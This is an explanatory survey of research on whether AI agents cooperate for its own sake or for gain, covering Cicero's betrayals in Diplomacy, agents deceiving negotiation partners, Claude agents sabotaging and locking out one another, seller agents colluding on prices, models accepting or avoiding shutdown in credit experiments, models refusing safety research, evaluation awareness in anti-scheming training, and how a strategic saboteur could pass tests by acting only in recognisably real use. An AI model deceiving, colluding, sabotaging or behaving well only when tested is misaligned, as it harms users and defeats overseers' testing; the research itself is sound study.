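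Some evidence suggests that models, at least weaker ones, may cooperate at the end of a game simply because they haven't worked out that defecting would benefit them. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), smaller models gave the same response whether or not the game had a known end. A larger one distinguished the two kinds of game, but no model in the study reasoned backwards from the last round. However, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that the weight agents seemed to give to the other side's profit shrank steadily as the end approached, as expected if their cooperation was instrumental.

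Researchers can misread such results too. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) originally compared models' cooperation with the prediction that selfish players defect throughout a game of known length. A corrected version notes that the models weren't told how long the game was. They cooperated about 89–95% of the time through round 15, but selfish players who expected the game to continue could have done the same.

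### Situations that separate the two

An imitator gives itself away when it imitates badly or when imitation stops paying.

Which side an AI system's mistakes favor can be more informative than how many it makes. Suppose a seller's billing agent makes ten errors in a year and all ten are overcharges. If errors were equally likely to favor either side, this would happen about one time in a thousand. How the agent handles the errors it discovers also matters, because refunding an overcharge that the customer hasn't noticed costs the seller money. A selfish agent would do this only if it expected the gain in reputation to make up for the refund.

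To tell the types apart, a choice has to cost the imitator more than its good reputation is worth. With an 80% chance of another round, a selfish player expects 10 from continued cooperation. Suppose that in one round it can take a prize instead, which costs its partner 1 and ends the game. The selfish player accepts any prize above 10. A player that counts its partner's points as much as its own values continued cooperation at 20, so it refuses any prize below 21. A prize of 15 separates them. (A prize of 30 doesn't, because both would take it.)

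One such choice can be stronger evidence than a long record of routine behavior. If a competitor would take the prize nine times in ten and a cooperator one time in twenty, a single refusal raises the probability that the system is a cooperator from 50% to about 90%. The next section describes experiments that vary the stakes in this way.

A patient competitor can still pass. If it expects a chance at a prize of 1,000 later, it will turn down 15 now, and testers can't usually offer the largest prize a system might one day be able to take. It will also pass if it recognises the offer as a test. The inference still assumes that the agent is competent, since a selfish agent that miscalculates the value of the future might refuse the prize by mistake.

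### Cicero

In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for territory. They negotiate in private and then all submit their moves at once. They don't have to keep their promises. A player can rarely advance without allies, but only one can win outright, so every alliance is temporary.

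In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 online games without telling its 82 opponents that they were playing a machine. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) reported that people often preferred working with it to working with other humans.

Its makers described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. The design goes some way towards explaining what they meant:

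1. Cicero predicts what each player will do, using the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses the move that does best for itself against those predictions, with a small weight on what a human would be likely to do after the same conversation.
3. It writes messages that fit this planned move and a move it would like its partner to make.
4. It discards messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would lower its own expected result.
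5. It repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message, and finally plays its latest plan.

A message could therefore match Cicero's plan when it was sent but be false by the time the players moved. The filter in step 4 could also remove a truthful warning that Cicero was about to attack. Each message was supposed to be sincere, but the plan behind it was meant to help Cicero's own position.

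In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues rejected the makers' description and called Cicero an expert liar. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany it was ready to attack. They argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise. They also describe Cicero breaking non-aggression deals and explaining a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

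The two sides partly disagree about what deception is. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make messages match Cicero's current plan. Park and colleagues count any regular pattern of behaviour that creates false beliefs and serves some end other than truth, whether or not the system has intentions. The North Sea case clearly qualifies by that standard. It is harder to tell whether the deception was premeditated, because Cicero replanned after every message and might have switched plans twice. Finding out would take a log of its plans, not just a transcript. Bakhtin and colleagues also say that Cicero didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game, so it at least wasn't calculating the value of a reputation the way Kreps and colleagues describe.

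Park and colleagues chose their examples from transcripts and gave no rates. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured some rates in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* by running 24 games between Cicero and people who knew a machine was playing. They recorded what each player planned before talking, what they said and what they did.

| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
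| Messages the receiver thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke commitments half as often as they did. They were generally poor at spotting lies, and they lied more to Cicero than to one another.

The first row should be read with caution. Only about half of the broken commitments that the automatic detector flagged were real, and the detector looked for promises about particular moves, so it could miss the betrayal of a general alliance. A player can also do a lot of damage with one false promise among hundreds of true messages. The low rate is therefore compatible with the cases that Park and colleagues found.

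Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, mostly through good moves. In another 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 territories compared with sending random messages, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that Cicero had seen a lot of Diplomacy and knew what moves to make, but struggled to be convincing and didn't react much to what others told it.

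A competitor that can win without lying has little reason to lie, so it may keep more of its promises than a weaker player with the same goal. This makes its record of kept promises less reassuring.

### Secret goals and private deals

Diplomacy rewards tactical skill so heavily that it is a poor test of how agents use alliances. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game for that purpose. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player can send troops to strengthen an opponent and can open one private conversation of up to eight messages, but deals aren't binding.

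For much of one game, the agent playing Yellow was a helpful ally to Blue while hiding that their objectives clashed. It allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted Blue's support and then won by betraying Blue.

The researchers ran 82 games in which one person played against three AI agents, then reran the same starting positions with only AI agents. The agents used six models made by Google, OpenAI and xAI. To judge whether an agent's message was deceptive, the researchers read its private reasoning, which they didn't have for people.

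| Player | Games won | Negotiations with a deceptive message | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.5% | – | 65.4% |
| Mixed AI agents | 22.0% | 20.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 31.2% | 77.7% |
| Mixed AI agents told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its partners more often than the mixed agents did, yet kept more of its agreements. A partner who judged players by how often they kept agreements would have trusted the more deceptive one. The agents in the last row were told to deceive, and their results come from a larger set of games. In that set, the same agents without the instruction won 22.2% of games, deceived in 21.1% of negotiations and kept 70.6% of their agreements. The instruction roughly quadrupled the rate of deception but lowered the share of agreements kept by only about eight points. Much of the deception evidently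 took forms other than breaking a deal, such as hiding an objective.

Cooperating helped agents win this game. Those that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3% of the time. People bargained harder than the agents, closing 83.5% of their negotiations compared with 94.0%. They promised an opponent troops in about one in 16 deals, whereas the mixed agents did so in more than one in three. The mixed agents' generosity probably didn't help them much, since they won more often when told to ask for more support or to propose deals that favoured themselves (30.9% of the time in both cases).

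These figures don't show how often the same models would deceive a customer, because the instructions said that only one player could win, and lying is part of such games. But O'Neill and colleagues note that an ordinary game was enough to bring out deception and betrayal that the models would refuse if someone asked for them directly.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

In the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, agents sabotaged one another while translating the same code into different programming languages, although nobody had told them they were competing. Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

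All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging each other. Some runs ended with one agent locking the others out, or with all but one giving up. In many runs the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, removed the harmful code they had written, agreed on a truce, sometimes apologised, and asked for a human to step in.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. But Mythos agents often locked the others out before making peace. In those runs, an observer would have called the agent a ruthless competitor after seeing only the first part and a cooperator after seeing only the end. The agents were negotiating with copies of themselves, which may have made agreement easier than it would be with another company's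 model.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the software performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had proposed this apparently fair contest on measurable performance partly because it expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal self-serving but principled, and reminded itself not to be seen picking a measure that suited it. The other agents conceded gracefully when they lost.

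Performance is a reasonable way to choose between versions, the other agents were free to object, and human negotiators often propose rules that favour them, so it would be too harsh to call the contest a trick. But a transcript of the agents' messages would have shown only a constructive offer, not that the contest favoured the Rust agent. The offer would have been better evidence of fairness if the Rust agent had suggested a measure on which it expected to lose, or had let someone without a stake choose the measure. The losing agents cooperated with the winner by abandoning their own users' instructions, and those users might have preferred to decide for themselves.

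Anthropic also describes a case where cooperation could pass for competition. Three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost every seller the same amount. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A customer comparing those listings might have thought the sellers were competing hard.

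## Can experiments separate cooperation for its own sake from cooperation for gain?

Experiments can partly separate the two motives by removing what a system gains from helping and checking whether it still helps. The change must affect only the gain, which is hard to arrange with language models because one added sentence can change several things at once.

### A test of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says, roughly, that an agent acts for the sake of an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he acts for the sake of the money. He would still light the fire if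 the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was not his aim, even if he knew it would happen.

The test counts an outcome as intended whether it is the agent's final goal or a means to that goal. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. An agent that helps someone to earn a reward likewise intends the help, so guaranteeing the help doesn't reveal whether the agent cares about the person.

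Suppose an agent can spend 1 point to repair a colleague's file, which is worth 3 points to the colleague. A colleague with a working file gives the agent a good rating, worth 2 points to the agent. One agent counts only its own points, and another counts the colleague's points as much as its own. The table shows what each option is worth to each agent.

| | Selfish agent: repair, leave | Caring agent: repair, leave |
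|---|---|---|
| Nothing assured | 1, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Working file and rating both assured | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Only the rating assured | 1, 2 | 4, 2 |

Both agents repair the file in the first case and leave it in the second. They differ only when the rating is safe and the file is still broken.

An agent may also act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. If one of these outcomes were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she might still give, which would wrongly suggest that it didn't matter to her. Their refined definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would make her stop giving if all of them were guaranteed. An agent that stops cooperating may also still care about its colleague. If it valued each of the colleague's points at a quarter of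 its own, it would stop repairing files once its rating was safe, because the colleague's gain would be worth only 0.75 to it and it would have to give up 1 point.

Observers rarely know an agent's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour, in which an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. Other researchers had trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they put the coin in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Ward and colleagues proved that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains from it.

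Language models don't reliably meet those conditions. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it weigh harm more heavily against helpfulness.

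### The credit experiment

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed experiments to find out why AI agents cooperate with one another. One of their examples is the Hugging Face incident, where some agents seemed to give up their own chances of success to help the group. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy of itself even when their rewards conflict, while one that helps because copies share its goals should stop.

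The experiments told a model that it was one of many running on a platform. Each model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits for upkeep after every round. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down permanently. In later rounds, it can spend credits on whatever it likes. The model then chose between two packages of work, each specifying tasks for itself and for another model. There were four kinds of choice:

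- **Credits.** The other model gets 40 credits, or the chooser gets some other number. A chooser that is indifferent at 40 values the other's credits as much as its own. One that is indifferent at 10 values them a quarter as much.
- **The chooser's survival.** The chooser has 9 credits. It can earn the 1 credit it needs to survive, or shut down and let the other model earn 10,000.
- **The other model's survival.** The other model has 9 credits. The chooser can earn 100 for itself, or let the other earn the 1 credit it needs.
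- **Tasks.** Both models earn the same, but the chooser can take on work it likes less so that the other gets more of the work the chooser prefers. GPT Sol 5.6, for instance, preferred labelling data to tutoring.

Perrault and Wilder described the other model in seven ways. It could be the chooser's "continuation", a "fork" of the chooser, another copy with a different history, or a different model. The other three descriptions were of a different model with similar goals, one with similar capabilities, and one that spends spare credits on video games.

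They also varied the conditions. In the private condition, the other model would never learn about the choice. In the public condition, future counterparties could see the chooser's decisions. In the "repeated evaluation" condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulated evaluation used for training, which would run many times, and that its reward was the average number of credits it accumulated.

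Each inference from behaviour to motive needs its own assumption:

| Change | Informative result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Make choices public | More generosity suggests a motive of gain | Publicity doesn't alter how much the chooser cares about the other |
| Offer pleasant work instead of credits | Generosity suggests regard for the other | The other's pleasant work has little further use to the chooser |
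| Call the other a "fork" instead of a "continuation" | Different treatment suggests regard for the other | Both are equally useful to the chooser |
| Make the other more or less useful | No change counts against a motive of gain | A change in regard doesn't cancel out the change in usefulness |

The opposite results often show little. If a model treats its continuation and its fork alike, for example, it may care about both equally. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several experiments that rest on different assumptions.

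The second assumption depends on models having tastes in work. *AI Revealed Preferences (2026)* provides some evidence that they do. It had 20 models choose tasks that they then had to perform, and found that the models had similar preferences. But giving an unrelated model one's own favourite work is kind only if that model likes it too, and the prompts didn't say whether it did. A model might be less generous to an unrelated model because it is less sure what the other model prefers.

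### Three models in private and in public

In private, OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 gave credits for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as much weight as its own credits, and gave other models' credits less. It often accepted its own shutdown so that its "continuation" could have 10,000 credits, but hardly ever did so for its "fork", although the two descriptions differed only in that word.

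When choices were public, Sol valued other models' credits more highly and gave up its preferred tasks more often, as one would expect if it was cooperating partly for its reputation. Publicity didn't make it more willing to shut down for another model, or less willing to let another model shut down.

The Chinese model GLM 5.3 followed a similar pattern. It gave more credits and preferred tasks to less closely related models when its choices were public. It also showed some concern for keeping every kind of counterparty running, about equally in private and in public. Perrault and Wilder conclude that both models combined some regard for others with calculation about their own gain.

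Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost everyone in private. It valued other models' credits as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown so that they could have 10,000 credits, and turned down 100 credits if taking them would shut another model down. It preferred varied work to any one task, but nearly always gave up some variety so that the other model could have more. It behaved almost the same way in public. Perrault and Wilder infer that motives other than gain explain most of its cooperation.

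That reading is reasonable, but a model that already makes the generous choice nearly every time has little room to become more generous in public. Publicity may also be a weak incentive, since Tewolde and colleagues found that reputation sustained cooperation less well than repeated play did. In the public condition, Fable refused to answer 43 of 48 requests when offered the choice of shutting down for its continuation, so that result is based on five answers.

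Fable's one main exception was that, in all three conditions, it was more willing to let the other model shut down when that model spent its spare credits on video games. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that Fable always picked the generous-looking option. It also means Fable's help depended partly on whether it approved of how the recipient used its spare credits, which would be an unwelcome trait in an assistant.

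### Why a model might favour its copies

Sol may have treated its continuation as itself, in which case giving it 10,000 credits was more like moving money to a savings account than showing regard for someone else. Perrault and Wilder point out that AI agents may not draw a firm line between themselves and others. The difference between "continuation" and "fork" shows that Sol responded to how close the relationship sounded, but Sol could have either cared more about a close relative or extended its own interests to a future self.

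Selfish agents may also cooperate with copies of themselves because, as mentioned earlier, copies are likely to decide alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In the dilemma from the first section, suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability q and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 to A, and defecting is worth 0. If A is selfish and reasons this way, it cooperates whenever q is above one third. This reasoning is controversial because A's choice doesn't cause B's.

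Eight of the nine models in the study defected essentially every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Six of the nine always defected when told they were 0% similar to their partner and always cooperated when told they were 100% similar. In their written reasoning, they mostly discussed their own payoff and rarely mentioned the pair's welfare. GPT 5.4 mini kept defecting even at 100%. Some models cooperated significantly less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity.

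Perrault and Wilder designed their repeated-evaluation condition to give a model that expects its copies to act alike more reason to be generous. If every copy helps the others, each also receives help, which can raise the average. But Sol and GLM became less generous to nearly everyone in this condition, so expecting copies to act alike is a poor explanation of their earlier generosity.

Fable did begin to favour its copies, valuing their credits above those of other models. It also became more willing to let a copy, or a model with similar goals, shut down in exchange for credits. This fits an agent trying to maximise the total for a group of similar agents. The same model had seemed almost impartial without the extra paragraph, which supports Perrault and Wilder's warning that current models don't have very firm dispositions here.

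### What the written reasoning left out

If models explained their motives accurately, much of this experimental work would be unnecessary. Perrault and Wilder checked whether the reasons a model gave could explain the changes in its choices. They had GPT Sol 5.6 label whether each response mentioned reputation or repayment as a reason to cooperate, or disapproval of video games as a reason not to. The researchers agreed with 90% of the labels in a sample of 50.

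GLM's full reasoning was available, and most of the change in its behaviour usually came from responses that stated the relevant motive. But when GLM treated the video-game player differently in sharing out tasks, its reasoning didn't clearly give the games as the reason. Several changes in Sol's behaviour were almost absent from its reasoning. Fable's reasoning was more informative, though some changes were also missing from it.

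OpenAI and Anthropic provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, so a motive missing from a summary might have appeared in the full reasoning. An outside investigator therefore can't treat a summary that mentions only kindness as proof that the model wasn't thinking about its reputation.

### Other models, not people

Every counterparty in the credit experiment was another AI model, so none of the choices tested whether Sol, GLM or Fable would give anything up for a human. Generosity between models may even be bad for people. If the credits belonged to the agent's owner, an agent that valued a stranger's credits as much as its own would be giving away the owner's money.

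Models can treat people and machines differently even when everything else is the same. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the users of AI assistants. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who mostly wanted to exploit others. The copies then played a trust game, in which a model can send up to $10 to another player. The amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return.

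The copies trained on stories of exploitation sent $7.30 to a person with a record of ten fair exchanges, but $3.70 to someone with the same record whom the prompt called a user of AI assistants. After a record of ten exploitative exchanges, they sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device. So a result about one kind of counterparty may not apply to another.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a version in which repayment was impossible, which comes closer to testing regard for people directly. In that version, the copies trained on stories of helpful users gave more to AI users on average. The amounts the other copies gave varied considerably between training runs.

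Studies with real people usually involve repeated games, where a selfish agent has good reason to cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos expanded their experiment to 234 participants and found that GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round at least 90% of the time and rarely defected first. The chance of another round was 80%, and with the payoffs they used, selfish players can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least 35%. GPT-5.2 mostly played something like tit-for-tat and punished defection for longer than people did, as either a selfish or a fair-minded agent might.

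### Contributions at zero risk

Some models keep contributing to a shared pool when it benefits no one. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games with five models. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into the pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability stated in the prompt.

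If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays and the risk is p, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group when the risk is above one half and worse when it is below. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%. Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive risk.

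At zero risk, everyone's savings are safe and the pool pays nothing back, so a contribution is lost. Neither self-interest nor concern for the other players can justify it. Four of the models contributed anyway. The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40, at zero risk.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Also told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
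| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. Removing such language made little difference, but when the models were told that only their own payoff mattered, two almost stopped contributing and a third contributed much less. Huynh and colleagues call the flat contributions a default, by which they mean the behaviour and not any reasoning behind it.

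The models may have been trying to follow instructions. The original prompt gave them a target but didn't specify what they were playing for, so a model could reasonably assume that its job was to reach the target. The last column fits this explanation for Haiku, Gemini and Qwen. But the researchers didn't try a prompt saying that only the group's payoff mattered, so the extra sentence may have worked either by making the goal clear or by making it selfish.

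The experiment also included something close to Ward and colleagues' test. When a model's five partners always paid 4 units, the pool reached its target after six rounds at the latest. After that, Gemini and Luna stopped paying and Haiku paid about 1 more unit per game, but Qwen paid 8.1 and Grok 16.2. Reaching the target evidently wasn't the whole reason for Qwen's and Grok's contributions. (The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this may be bad arithmetic.)

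At different levels of risk, Haiku, Gemini and Luna contributed almost the same amount, even though they mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked them separately which strategy earned more. Ignorance of the payoffs was therefore not the main explanation for the flat contributions either. Extreme caution could explain these contributions when there was some risk, but not when the risk was zero.

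### Does a fixed habit count as cooperation?

Habitually contributing one's share is cooperation if we judge by conduct, and it can be valuable. Groups of Gemini agents reached the target in every game, and a partner could plan on their contributions. The habit also doesn't depend on anyone watching. But it isn't evidence of goodwill, because an agent that contributes when nobody benefits may have the same reason for contributing when somebody benefits.

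A habit of paying the equal share can also waste resources. At a 10% risk, a player who pays it keeps 20 units, while a player in a group where nobody pays keeps 36 on average. An agent with this habit would cost its owner an average of 16 units without making the other players better off.

A habit may also contain a flaw that shows only in particular circumstances. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always fell slightly short of the target. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, though all six agents would have looked like reliable contributors through round nine.

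Other games suggest that many models stick to a pattern in situations where people adjust. In public goods games, people typically contribute less as the rounds go on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions (2026)* found this decline in only one of eleven models. Seven contributed more at the end than at the beginning, and three contributed exactly the same amount at both points.

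### Differences between developers

Models from different companies compete in similar ways but differ greatly in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their scores on an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38, and they coordinated 62% to 85% of the time in games that reward it. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

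This suggests that skill in competition and willingness to cooperate come from different parts of training. The study attributes the shared skill to the mathematical and logical text that all models learn from, and the differences in cooperation to each company's later training. It observed only finished models, so it couldn't test that explanation directly.

Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If a business tested one version of an agent and then upgraded, the new version could negotiate very differently.

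The largest gap calls for some caution because the study used different opponents for different models. GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well as simple programmed strategies, while Opus 4.6 faced only the programmed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. But Gemini 3 Flash played in the same set of games as GPT-5 Nano and cooperated almost 40 times as often.

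A model that cooperates often may still be cooperating for gain. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round nine, but never in the tenth and last round. A selfish player building a reputation would do the same. The Claude models' continued cooperation in the last round is better evidence of another motive, although they may not have reasoned backwards from the end.

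### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that another round of prisoner's dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. She has four objections:

1. The games are too simple for the results to carry over to real situations. More complex games are harder to interpret, because success may reflect general reasoning ability instead of cooperativeness.
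2. Language models respond strongly to how a prompt presents a game. The classic games also probably appear in their training data.
3. Current models are not very strategic, so a choice that looks cooperative may not reflect any intention. This could give false reassurance about later models that pursue goals more competently.
4. Models may recognise an artificial game as a test and behave differently because of it.

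Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead, and finding out how each one affects their interactions. She lists five groups of properties: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, dealing with norms, and strategic ability. Researchers could test each property with many different tasks, some of which wouldn't look like tests. She notes that researchers can treat many of the properties as either capabilities or propensities.

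In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model exchange information that each needed for its tasks. The sender neither gained nor lost anything by sharing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result. This rose to 95% when the software answered all requests automatically, so o3 could do the work. When the software instead made all the requests and left o3 to answer them, the group achieved 15%. Testing these steps separately showed that the main problem was o3 withholding information, which the group's score alone wouldn't have shown.

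The two October 2026 studies, on credits and on collective risk, cover some of the properties on Tilli's list:

| Property | Question | Evidence from the two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Does the agent help others at a cost to itself? | Offers of credits, preferred tasks and survival |
| Impartiality | Do irrelevant differences affect whom it helps? | Sol's treatment of a "continuation" and a "fork" |
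| Accountability | Does it assume that its reputation will matter? | Private and public choices |
| Rationality | Can it work out what pays, and does it act on that? | Questions about payoffs, compared with contributions |
| Trustworthiness | Does it keep commitments at a cost? | None |

Neither study overcomes the objection about simplicity. Perrault and Wilder used a fictional economy and expect their results to have limited value for predicting behaviour elsewhere. They present the experiment mainly as a method for testing future agents, which they think will have more stable dispositions. Huynh and colleagues limit their claims to five models and one game.

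The studies partly support Tilli on framing. When Huynh and colleagues varied the wording, four of the five models kept contributing roughly the same amount under most versions. But Qwen contributed almost twice as much after the researchers deleted two phrases hinting at an equal split, and Sol's willingness to shut down for another model depended on a single word. A researcher who tried only one wording could have mistaken either result for a stable trait.

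Her objection about weak strategy applies less to newer models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives the highest payoff whatever the partner does, to check whether models understood the incentives. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost all the time, unlike the older models in the study. But the collective-risk game showed that a model can understand the incentives and still not act on them.

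The two studies do least to answer the remaining objection, that models recognise tests. Perrault and Wilder looked for any mention of a test or simulation in the models' reasoning and stated reasons. In the private condition, GLM mentioned one in 19% of responses and Fable in 4%, while Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. But models may recognise a test without mentioning it, since even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, GLM mentioned it only 46% of the time and Fable 29%.

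Tilli would still use simulated games to check predictions. Researchers would first measure the properties of some agents, predict how they will behave together, and then run the game. She warns that the list of properties may be incomplete or badly defined. The motives of today's models come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so we may learn little from them about agents that companies train for other purposes.

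## Can testing catch a system that only appears to cooperate?

Testing can catch a system that only appears to cooperate, provided the system doesn't hide what it does or can't tell that it is being tested. A pass is harder to interpret, because a system that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave well in the test but not in real use.

### Training against covert misconduct

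In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how they taught the models written principles against such actions and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

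However, the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added some. Recognising a test therefore causes at least part of the good behaviour, so the fall from 13% to 0.4% may overstate the benefit to users.

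A model can learn about tests from its training data too. The research roundup *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* mentions a finding that models score as safer on benchmarks after training on text about how evaluations are designed. Developers who publish their evaluation methods for others to check may therefore make those methods less useful.

Some uncooperative behaviour is easy to see. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. A refusal is inconvenient, but the researcher knows about it and can give the work to somebody else.

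### What a clean test result is worth

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works out how much testing reveals about a system that chooses its behaviour in order to pass. In its example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it planted no security flaws in them, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant may be a saboteur whose only goal is to plant flaws in real use.

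If the saboteur plants flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, the tests will almost certainly catch it, as in the earlier calculation about clean records. But a strategic saboteur can choose when to plant them:

| What the saboteur can tell | When it plants flaws | Chance of passing | Flaws in real use if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't adapt | 1% of the time | Under 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Tests and real use look the same | About 0.1% of the time | 37% | 10 |
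| 2% of real uses are unmistakable | Only in those uses | 100% | 200 |
| It always knows which is which | In every real use | 100% | 10,000 |

(The 2% in the third row is an invented figure, to show the size of the effect.)

In the second row, the saboteur must weigh planting more flaws against the risk of being caught. Doubling the number of tests makes it plant flaws half as often, so its chance of passing stays at about 37%, but the expected number of flaws falls to 5. If honest work also gave it at least about a thousandth of the benefit it gets from a flaw, its best strategy would be never to plant one. The saboteur would then behave perfectly for as long as any job might be a test.

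In the third row, extra tests achieve nothing because the saboteur behaves well until it sees something that no test could contain, such as a record of events too recent or too detailed for the testers to have made up. In the reverse case, many tests look artificial, but nothing in real use distinguishes it from a realistic test. The saboteur then acts when a job looks ordinary, so a single realistic test can catch it. Features of real use that testers can't imitate are therefore a bigger problem than a few clumsy tests.

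All four rows assume that the company recognises a planted flaw when it sees one. Kovařík and colleagues also let the saboteur do whatever harm the company can't detect or would put down to an honest mistake. A saboteur with that option never has a reason to do the job properly, even in a test.

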